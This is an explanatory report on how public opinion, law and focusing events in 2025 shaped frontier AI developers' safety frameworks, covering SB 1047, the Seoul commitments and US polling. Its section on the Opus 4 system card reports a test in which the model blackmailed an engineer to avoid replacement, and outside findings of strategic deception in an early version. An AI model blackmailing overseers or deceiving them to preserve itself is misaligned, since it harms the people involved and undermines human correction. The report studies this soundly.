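# Public and government concern about AI risk in 2025, and its effect on frontier developers

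## Frontier developers and the rules they faced in January 2025

During 2025 governments and the public paid more attention to the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), and the first laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable AI models passed or took effect. Some of these risks are familiar, such as fraud and false information. Others are catastrophic risks, meaning that a model could cause, or help someone cause, mass casualties or very large damage. The companies responded with new safety documents, revised promises and lobbying. How much of this the politics of 2025 brought about depends on what the companies were already doing, and already had to do, when the year began. In January 2025 they had promised a fair amount, but the law required very little of them.

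### The developers and their documents

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as the most capable foundation models, a class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to build and can serve many applications. Its examples from March 2025 include OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 and xAI's Grok-3, and models from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Tencent.

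"Most capable" is too vague for a law, so lawmakers have often set thresholds based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, while President Biden's 2023 AI order set its reporting threshold at 10^26, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

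A safety framework is a policy in which a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a policy should cover how the developer finds risks, how much risk it will accept, which safeguards it will use, and who inside the company is responsible for decisions and oversight.

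The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, treats predefined thresholds as essential to every framework because they determine when a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. These thresholds produce "if-then" commitments. Bommasani and colleagues describe one in Anthropic's policy in early 2025, under which the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, if a model could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

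A system card, or model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. In the February 2025 card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that there was a "substantial probability" that its next model would need the ASL-3 safeguards. In the same month, OpenAI rated its own technology a "Medium" risk in three areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, and a model's ability to operate without human oversight.

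A framework is mainly a published commitment about future conduct, while a system card mainly discloses what a developer has already done and found. A company can publish a demanding framework and then release a model with a system card that discloses little, or the reverse. In January 2025, neither American nor European law yet required developers to publish either document.

### What counts as pressure

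Pressure here means anything that raises a developer's expected cost of carrying on as before. Expected cost is the size of a possible loss multiplied by its probability. If a company sees a one-in-five chance of a $10 million penalty, the expected cost is $2 million, whether the uncertainty is about a court's verdict or a bill's passage into law.

Pressure can reach a developer through four channels:

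- law in force, which attaches a penalty or a duty to present conduct
- threatened law, meaning a bill or a credible promise of one
- liability, the prospect of paying damages to people whom a product has harmed
- reputation, the loss of standing with customers, staff, investors or officials

Public worry becomes pressure only through one of these four. All of them existed in January 2025, but they differed greatly in strength.

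### Reputation and the Seoul commitments

In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI). Among other things, the companies promised to share information about safety practices and about attempts to get around safeguards. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) examines the commitments for gaps.

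A more specific set followed on 21 May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at an AI summit in Seoul that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The sixteen included all the large American developers, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. In the text, which the document archive AGORA preserves as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, in France. Each had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, explain how it would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model reached one. "In the extreme", a signatory would not develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds.

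That last promise is strongly worded, but the rest of the text gives the signatories wide discretion. The commitments are voluntary. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input, and judges for itself whether a model stays below them. It may change its approach later if it publicly explains why, and it may withhold sensitive commercial information if the harm of releasing it would be disproportionate to the benefit. The text sets no penalty for breaking the commitments, though a developer that did so risked embarrassment and perhaps a legislature more willing to regulate.

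Some signatories had also promised little that was new to them. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI policy, the Seoul commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. The other signatories were now expected to adopt frameworks too. The deadline was the Paris summit of 10–11 February 2025, as *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) points out.

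According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least twelve companies had published or announced a safety framework by November 2025, and more than half of those announcements came in 2025. The count alone is poor evidence that the year's politics prompted these frameworks, because a developer that published its first one around the Paris summit was keeping, or nearly keeping, a promise from May 2024.

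The British government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more organisations had joined by 7 February 2025. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the total at twenty and reports that eight of them, including all three Chinese signatories, had failed to publish a framework.

Outsiders can put pressure on developers that make weak commitments by grading those commitments. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. The researchers suggest that companies often respond to public assessment when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. This is plausible, but the scores cannot confirm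 it because they measure companies' written commitments rather than their conduct.

### Law in force

In January 2025, the EU had the only broad statute on general-purpose models, the AI Act, which it had adopted in 2024. The Act's duties for such models would not apply until later in 2025, but they already put some pressure on companies planning new models.

The nearest equivalent in the United States was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful "dual-use" models. The reports had to cover the company's training plans, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone needs to run a copy), how the company protected those weights, and the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model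 do harm. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, the reports had to include any red-team results on biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and whether a model could copy itself.

The order applied by default to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered large computing clusters. This section of the order gave the government information about what developers were building, but it did not forbid them to release a model that had done badly in a test.

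The requirement to submit safety tests ended on 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists Biden's AI order among the dozens Trump revoked that day. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, Trump called the requirement overly burdensome and bad for innovation.

At the federal level, only voluntary cooperation remained. Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Congress had passed no law on catastrophic risk from AI. In July 2026,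 the research service still presented mandatory testing before release as an option Congress might consider.

The states had been more active, but on other issues. Bommasani and colleagues count hundreds of state AI bills in 2024 alone. Utah had required chatbots in various uses to identify themselves as artificial, Colorado had imposed a duty of care over automated decisions, and California had passed a watermarking law that would take effect in 2026, but none of these laws addressed models that might help someone build a weapon.

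### Threatened law and SB 1047

California had come close to such a law. At the end of August 2024, its legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act (SB 1047). *California Governor Vetoes Bill to Create First-in-Nation AI Safety Measures* (2024), an Associated Press report published by Broadband Breakfast, described the AI industry as evolving rapidly "with little oversight".

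The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train, plus some expensive modified versions of them. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined the "critical harm" it targeted as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; the same scale of harm from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it; and other comparably serious harms. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

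Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, write a safety and security protocol, and publish a redacted copy of the protocol. It could not have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, have an outside firm audit it every year. Employees who reported dangers to the state would have been protected from retaliation.

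The attorney general could have sought penalties for violations that caused death, injury or property damage, or that put public safety in imminent danger. The maximum penalty would have been 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for a later one. For a model at the bill's $100 million minimum, those maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million, not counting any damages.

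Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, fought SB 1047, according to *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) gave two main reasons. First, the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. Second, it did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, so a large model would face strict standards even for basic tasks.

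The first objection has some force. From 2027 a state agency would have revised the bill's computing threshold every year, but the $100 million floor would have changed only with inflation. The bill would therefore not have covered a cheap model trained from scratch, however capable it was. Bommasani and colleagues later took DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had fallen. The second objection applies less well to the bill. Someone who wants help with a weapon can ask an ordinary chatbot, so the setting in which a model is deployed is a poor guide to this danger.

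More important for developers, Newsom agreed with Wiener in the message that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. "Safety protocols must be adopted," he wrote, and he thought a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing. That same month he asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to prepare what became the California report. The veto made SB 1047's particular duties less likely to become law, but developers in January 2025 still had good reason to expect another California bill. Newsom signed one, the disclosure law SB 53, a year to the day after the veto.

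### Liability

Even without a special AI law, people injured by a product can sue its maker under ordinary liability rules. A family might, for example, claim that a chatbot contributed to a relative's death. The person suing has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care, which is difficult in an industry with few settled standards for what reasonable care means.

SB 1047 would have made that easier in suits by the state. It would have imposed an explicit duty of reasonable care, let the attorney general seek ordinary and punitive damages, and voided contract terms that shifted a developer's liability onto customers. Courts would have considered the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models, so a rival's stricter framework would have become evidence against a company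 with a weak one. Because the bill was vetoed, developers entered 2025 under general tort law, where a suit over harm to a single user was more likely than one over a catastrophe.

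## How worried the public was and how closely it followed AI

Opinion surveys measure several things that news reports often treat as one. Concern is how worried people say they are about AI. Awareness is how much they say they have heard or read about it. Salience is how much AI matters to them compared with other issues, for instance when they vote. Support for regulation is the share who want government to impose or tighten rules. In the United States in 2025, awareness rose, but concern hardly changed by the longest-running measure. Most people already favoured caution, and AI probably mattered little to how they voted.

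Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation, has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) gives the full series, and Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, add two related questions. In percentages of US adults, with people who lean towards a party counted among its supporters, the answers were:

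| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| – among Republicans | 45 | 45 | 59 | 55 | 50 | 49 |
| – among Democrats | 31 | 31 | 46 | 46 | 51 | 56 |
| Have heard or read "a lot" about AI | – | 26 | 33 | 40 | 47 | – |
| Want more control over AI in their own lives | – | – | – | 55 | 61 | – |

### Concern levelled off after 2023

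Concern jumped 14 points between 2022 and 2023, then stayed between 50% and 52%. The sample sizes show how little the later movements mean. Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives a sample of 5,410 for Pew's survey of August 2024. For two independent random samples, the margin of error on the change between them, at the usual 95% level, is

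1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number surveyed. With 51% of 5,410 people and 50% of 5,023, the margin is 1.9 points, so chance alone could easily have produced the one-point fall in 2025. Pew surveyed fewer people in June 2026 (3,488), and the margin on the rise from 50% to 52% is 2.2 points.

The true margins of error are wider, because pollsters weight the answers to match the population, which reduces precision. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a poll of 2,140 adults for which the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research states a margin of 2.9 points. The simple formula for a single share gives 2.1 points. If Pew loses precision at the same rate, its two margins become about 2.6 and 3.0 points. The jump in 2023 would be statistically significant even if Pew had surveyed only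 1,000 people each time.

Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters in which 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years before. If both polls had margins of error of about 3 points, the margin on the change is a little over 4, so the rise is probably real. It need not contradict Pew's flat trend, because Pew asks whether people are more concerned or more excited, and someone who was already more concerned will give the same answer after becoming more worried. Worry may have deepened among Americans who were already worried, without much change in their number. Fox also polled six months later in the year than Pew, and only among registered voters.

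Much of this worry had little to do with catastrophic risk. In Pew's June 2025 survey, 57% rated AI's risks to society as high and 25% rated its benefits as high. When Pew asked those who rated the risks as high to explain why in their own words, the most common answer was that AI would weaken human skills and connections. Among all adults surveyed, 53% thought AI would make people worse at thinking creatively, and half thought it would make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. Frontier developers' safety frameworks deal with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, so a rule aimed at those dangers would not address the weakening of human skills and connections.

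Americans took some large-scale threats seriously when pollsters raised them. In a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years, and 43% thought it very likely (Semafor, *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*, 2025). However, people who fear attacks by hostile states might want American developers to go faster.

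### Awareness kept rising

The share of Americans who had heard "a lot" about AI rose by seven points each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 2023 and 2025 it rose by 14 points, while concern fell by two. If hearing about AI reliably made people more worried, concern should have risen too.

Awareness of AI grew faster among younger adults than older ones. The share of adults under 30 who had heard a lot about AI rose from about a third in 2022 to 62% in 2025, while the share among those aged 65 and over rose 13 points to 32%. Although older adults had heard less about AI, they were more likely to want stronger regulation. In a 2025 survey of all 50 states by the Civic Health and Institutions Project, which Stanford HAI reproduces, 51% of people aged 65 and over said that federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, compared with 38% of those under 30.

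The share of respondents who wanted control over how AI is used in their own lives also rose, from 55% to 61% in a year, which is well outside the margin of error even with an allowance for weighting. But people might answer yes because they want to switch off an AI feature on their phone, so the answers don't show what they would require of OpenAI or Google.

### The parties converged, then changed places

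The national figure stayed flat while concern among Republicans and Democrats moved in opposite directions. In 2023 Republicans were 13 points more likely than Democrats to be mainly concerned about AI. By 2025 Republican concern had fallen nine points to 50% and Democratic concern had risen five points to 51%, a statistical tie. In 2026 Democratic concern rose another five points and Republican concern did not change.

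The new seven-point gap between the parties is unlikely to be due to chance. If each party's supporters made up a little under half of the 2026 sample, the margin of error on the gap is about 3.4 points by the simple formula and just under 5 after allowing for weighting. Most of the change came from the ends of the political spectrum. Pew Research Center found that concern among liberal Democrats rose from 45% in 2023 to 63% in 2026, while concern among conservative Republicans fell by 14 points. Concern among moderates in both parties hardly changed.

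President Trump's support for rapid AI development is a plausible cause of these shifts, but the timing only partly fits. Democratic concern was still at 46% in August 2024 and rose only afterwards, but Republican concern had already fallen four points by then, before Trump returned to office.

Republicans and Democrats were equally worried about AI in 2025, but they disagreed about whom to trust to regulate it. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) reports that in March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, while 33% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to do so. A legislator proposing a bill on AI risk could therefore expect voters in both parties to be worried but to disagree about which government should act.

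### How much the wording matters

Poll results depend heavily on the answers respondents can choose from. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. Pew offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were negative and 9% positive. Quinnipiac asked in March whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose harm and 34% good. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey and by well under two to one in Quinnipiac's.

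The negative share is almost the same in both, but the positive share differs. This suggests that many people who would call AI good if they had to choose are ambivalent when given that option. The finding that about half of Americans are mainly negative is therefore more reliable than any ratio of negative to positive answers. In all five surveys, more people were negative than positive. Few were strongly enthusiastic. Ipsos found that 2% thought AI "extremely good" for society, while 17% thought it "extremely bad".

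Roser also points out that Pew's 2021 question began with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". This makes comparisons with 2021 less reliable than comparisons between later years.

Surveys also differed on trust in government. Stanford HAI reports that Ipsos found only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, in a survey run from 21 March to 4 April 2025. During the same two weeks, Pew asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 44% said "a lot" or "some". The 13-point difference must come from the questions and the samples, because opinion cannot have moved that much in a few days.

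Roser used only probability samples, in which the pollster selects people at random from nearly the whole population. Quinnipiac dialled random telephone numbers, and the other four organisations used panels recruited at random, mostly by post. Opt-in panels, by contrast, let anyone sign up. Weighting can correct for age or education, but not for whatever made people join, or for members who click through without reading. Roser cites an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the question to its own panel, 3% agreed.

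YouGov, which polls for CBS News, uses an opt-in panel, so the percentages in any one of its polls are less reliable than Pew's. Its polls are useful for following changes over time, provided that the same kinds of people keep joining the panel.

### Support for rules

In a Fox News poll in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred careful development of AI to manage its risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. The question made respondents weigh safety against the risk of falling behind, rather than only asking whether they approved of safety.

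The same voters disagreed about who should oversee AI. The technology industry was the choice of 28%, state governments of 26%, Congress of 24% and the president of 11%. About one in ten wanted no regulation. The largest group therefore favored letting developers supervise themselves, roughly as they had under the voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024.

Opinion looked even less firm in the 50-state survey, where about a third of respondents nationally were not sure whether federal regulation would go too far or not far enough. Another 41% said it would not go far enough, and 27% said it would go too far. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers, with 45% and 40% saying "not far enough". In every state, more people feared too little regulation than too much.

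Specific safeguards attract much larger majorities. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9% were opposed. The two surveys are a year apart, but they also asked different things. It is easy to endorse a standard for companies, but judging whether federal regulation will go too far requires some idea of what the federal government is likely to do, which many people lacked in 2025.

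### Other countries

Ipsos's yearly survey of several countries, including the United States, shows a similar jump and plateau. According to Stanford HAI, the share of people who said AI products made them nervous was 39% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 50% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. The list of countries, 30 in the latest round, has changed over the years, so small changes are even less meaningful here than in Pew's series. The share who saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products also rose, from 55% to 59% in 2025.

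Americans were the least likely of any nationality surveyed to trust their own government, at 31%, compared with 39% in Great Britain, 81% in Singapore and a survey average of 54%. People in North America and Europe tended to be more nervous and less excited about AI than those in South-East Asia. In a separate Pew survey of 25 countries in 2025, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

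British concern has also grown slowly. The share of British adults who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, according to a study by King's College London and Responsible AI UK reported in To Thema Online's *4 στους 10 γυρίζουν την πλάτη στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Support for regulation was broader, with two-thirds of the public wanting AI companies closely regulated even if it slowed development, according to another King's College survey reported in ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*.

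### What changed in 2026

By autumn 2026, the news was full of warnings about AI agents acting outside human control, and even heads of frontier developers had called for slower development. General measures of public concern barely changed. In September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll.

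Pollsters had begun to ask about larger dangers. In the September poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. 30% said AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said the companies should slow down. Labow reports that in the AP-NORC poll from the same month, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly.

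These figures do not show that alarm had grown since 2025, because there are no earlier answers to the same questions to compare them with. Eight in ten voters had already preferred going slowly in the Fox poll the previous December. Human misuse still worried more people (52%) than autonomous AI agents did (33%).

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a sharper change, though from an opt-in panel. It also finds that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious. The AP-NORC poll found a similar gap, with 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans saying AI is developing too fast. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which also uses YouGov's panel, reports that views did not closely follow party. It found that most people wanted to slow AI down, but very few wanted to stop it completely because they also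 thought the country had to compete with China.

Worry about jobs showed the clearest rise since 2024. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. The increase came from Democrats, whose share rose 17 points to 75%, while the Republican share hardly changed.

### Worry and votes

People can tell a pollster that AI worries them and still vote based on other issues. Pollsters usually measure an issue's salience by asking people to name the country's most important problem without prompting, or to rank a list of issues. The 2025 questions described above asked about AI directly, so the answers don't show how it ranked against other issues.

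Indirect evidence suggests that AI was a low priority for the public. In a poll of 2,489 adults at the start of October 2025, CBS News found that people still judged the economy mainly by prices, and that most expected prices to keep rising. People saw AI as one more threat to jobs, and on balance expected it to reduce the number available in their own field over the next ten years. The many "not sure" answers in the 50-state survey also suggest that a good part of the public had no firm view for a politician to satisfy or offend.

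AI became a bigger election issue in 2026. Pew Research Center describes candidates in both parties debating data centres, regulation and jobs before the midterm elections. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that data centres had become prominent in major races. But data centres are a separate issue from whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and voters who cared about the latter had no obvious party to choose. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% said neither party would do a good job. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared for his job, told the paper, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

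There is little sign that voters in 2025 were ready to punish anyone over AI, so developers had no strong reason to fear them directly. Public opinion could still affect developers through legislators. Few people opposed safety standards, so politicians could propose them with little risk of annoying the public. Blocking the standards also carried little risk, since few supporters were likely to vote on the issue. This left more room for organised interests to influence the outcome, including developers that spent money on elections.

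Customers also put little pressure on AI companies in 2025. The share of voters who used AI at least monthly rose six points between June and December, to 48%, according to Fox News, although worry about AI was higher than two years earlier. But in Britain a year later, almost one in four adults told an Opinium poll that warnings about AI had led them to use it less or give it up, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most said they had only cut back, and the pollster had no way to check what they reported.

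## Events that drew political attention to AI risk in 2025

Politicians discussed AI risk more often in 2025, and particular events explain this better than public worry, which changed little that year. A focusing event is a sudden, widely reported event that moves an issue up the political agenda, as an oil spill does for tanker safety. Few of the AI events that officials took up in 2025 were disasters, and several were reports that AI companies published about their own models.

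### When an event changes policy

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984. He argued that people in government often don't notice a problem until something such as a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's own experience draws their attention to it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) uses a narrower definition that Thomas Birkland proposed in 1997. Under this definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare. It causes harm or reveals that harm is possible, the harm is concentrated on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland called such events "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention they will attract.

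Attention often fades without any new law. As DeLeo and colleagues note, school shootings in the United States reach the top of the agenda but seldom change policy, whereas the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Four conditions make a change more likely:

- The event is sudden.
- The harm is severe or easy to see.
- People can blame the harm on someone's conduct or on a failure of policy.
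- Advocates already have a proposal that they can present as the remedy.

Even then, a single event is rarely enough to change policy, which usually changes after experience of a problem has accumulated. Birkland (2019) argues in a conference draft, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, that focusing events can break deadlocks or speed up existing trends but do not create new policies by themselves. He does not count events that campaigners plan in advance, such as rallies, as focusing events.

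Kingdon distinguished focusing events, such as disasters, from indicators, which are statistics and other measures of how a problem is changing. Indicators usually affect the political agenda slowly, though a rapid build-up of them can affect it much as a disaster does. A company's safety tests resemble indicators because they measure a danger that has not yet hurt anyone.

### The blackmail test

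Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. The company's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 describes a test in which Opus 4 worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The testers gave it access to emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an extramarital affair. They also instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals.

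Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing Opus 4's values, and more often when they implied that the new system's values were different. Earlier Claude models also used blackmail in this test, but less often.

The 84% figure measures how often the model chose blackmail in a situation that Anthropic had deliberately made extreme, where its only options were blackmail or accepting its replacement. The rate of blackmail in ordinary use also depends on how often such a situation arises, which the test did not measure. When the model had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people making the decision.

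Anthropic found little evidence of systematic deception, and the model nearly always described its harmful actions openly. The company argued that it was unlikely to have missed many subtler attempts at self-preservation, because some of them should have been only moderately subtle and reviewers would have caught those. In dozens of hours of human review, they had found only blatant attempts.

The result showed that Anthropic's training did not reliably prevent blackmail when the model had a motive and an opportunity. Companies were starting to give models access to email and other tools, which made such opportunities more likely.

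The card also included findings from Apollo Research, an outside testing organisation. Apollo found that an early version of Opus 4 engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied, and advised against releasing that version, even within Anthropic. Anthropic attributed the results largely, but not entirely, to the early version's readiness to follow harmful instructions. It reduced this problem with further training, which included restoring a relevant dataset it had accidentally left out.

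### The stronger safeguards

Anthropic released Opus 4 under its stricter ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping with weapons of mass destruction. It had not established that the model crossed that threshold, but Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tasks such as acquiring a virus. The decision was not based on the blackmail test. Anthropic kept Sonnet 4 at the lower level.

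The safeguards combined limits on what users could obtain from the model with stronger security around the model. In a test of plainly harmful requests, Opus 4 gave a harmless response 98.43% of the time without the safeguards and 98.76% with them. The overall gain was small because the model already refused almost all of these requests and the safeguards focused on biology. When the testers repeated the biology-related requests, the safeguards blocked every harmful response.

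News coverage reported the two findings together. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that the safety rating was largely about weapons, then described the model's threat to reveal an engineer's affair. The blackmail story was easier to tell, but it was the weapons finding that had changed how Anthropic released the model.

### From system cards to Sacramento and Washington

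The clearest route from the system cards to legislation ran through the California report that followed the veto of SB 1047. Its authors published a draft in March 2025 and the final version in June. In the final version, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of risk from weapons and loss of control had grown since the draft. They relied heavily on the companies' own documents, including:

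- Anthropic's statement that it had added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule out the need for them
- OpenAI's warning in April that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats
- Google's disclosure that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks

A CalMatters article republished by Pasadena Now used the blackmail test to illustrate the report's account of how AI had changed since March. The article also noted that the final recommendations mirrored those in the draft. The new tests therefore strengthened the case for existing proposals.

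Those proposals reached the legislature in July. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for California legislators, described the bill as an attempt to implement the report's recommendations. The July version of the bill listed the capacity to commit extortion with little human intervention among a model's "dangerous capabilities". Blackmail is a form of extortion, but this does not prove that the drafters had Anthropic's test in mind. The Opus 4 system card was part of the evidence behind the bill, but Senator Wiener and the governor also had other reasons to want it.

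At a House hearing on competition with China on 25 June 2025, Representative Neal Dunn of Florida asked Jack Clark of Anthropic whether to worry about the blackmail test. Dunn stressed that it was an experiment but called it "a disturbing scenario to people like me". According to the hearing transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), Clark told him not to worry, because American AI companies did this research and published it openly. He recommended studying Chinese models for the same behaviour, since Americans would not otherwise hear about it.

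Dunn replied that he was not sure he felt much better. Members took the risk of losing control of AI unusually seriously at the hearing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, opened by playing a clip from *The Matrix*, according to Peter Wildeford's account, which thezvi reproduced in *Congress Asks Better Questions*. But members disagreed about what to do. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably frightened many of his colleagues, then asked whether too much attention to safety would slow the United States down. The same frightening test could be used to argue for stricter rules for American developers or for a faster race against Chinese ones.

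### OpenAI's biology rating

On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the level that triggers stronger safeguards. Like Anthropic in May, OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices developing biological weapons.

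The rating involved no victim or vivid story, and politicians made more use of public statements by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In a statement on 31 July, the two sponsors of New York's RAISE Act quoted his warnings that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking his company seriously (Gounardes, 2025, *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores*). They argued that he was making the case for their bill, which would require the largest developers to have safety protocols for severe risks.

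Both houses of the New York legislature had passed the RAISE Act before Altman made his remarks, so the remarks could not have influenced those votes. But they gave the bill's sponsors something to cite in urging the governor to sign it, and made it harder for the industry to dismiss the risk as something only outsiders imagined.

Advocates for stricter rules continued to use developers' reports after California enacted SB 53. A November brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), linked to news coverage of OpenAI's upgraded safeguards, Opus 4's biological risk and a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

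### The espionage campaign

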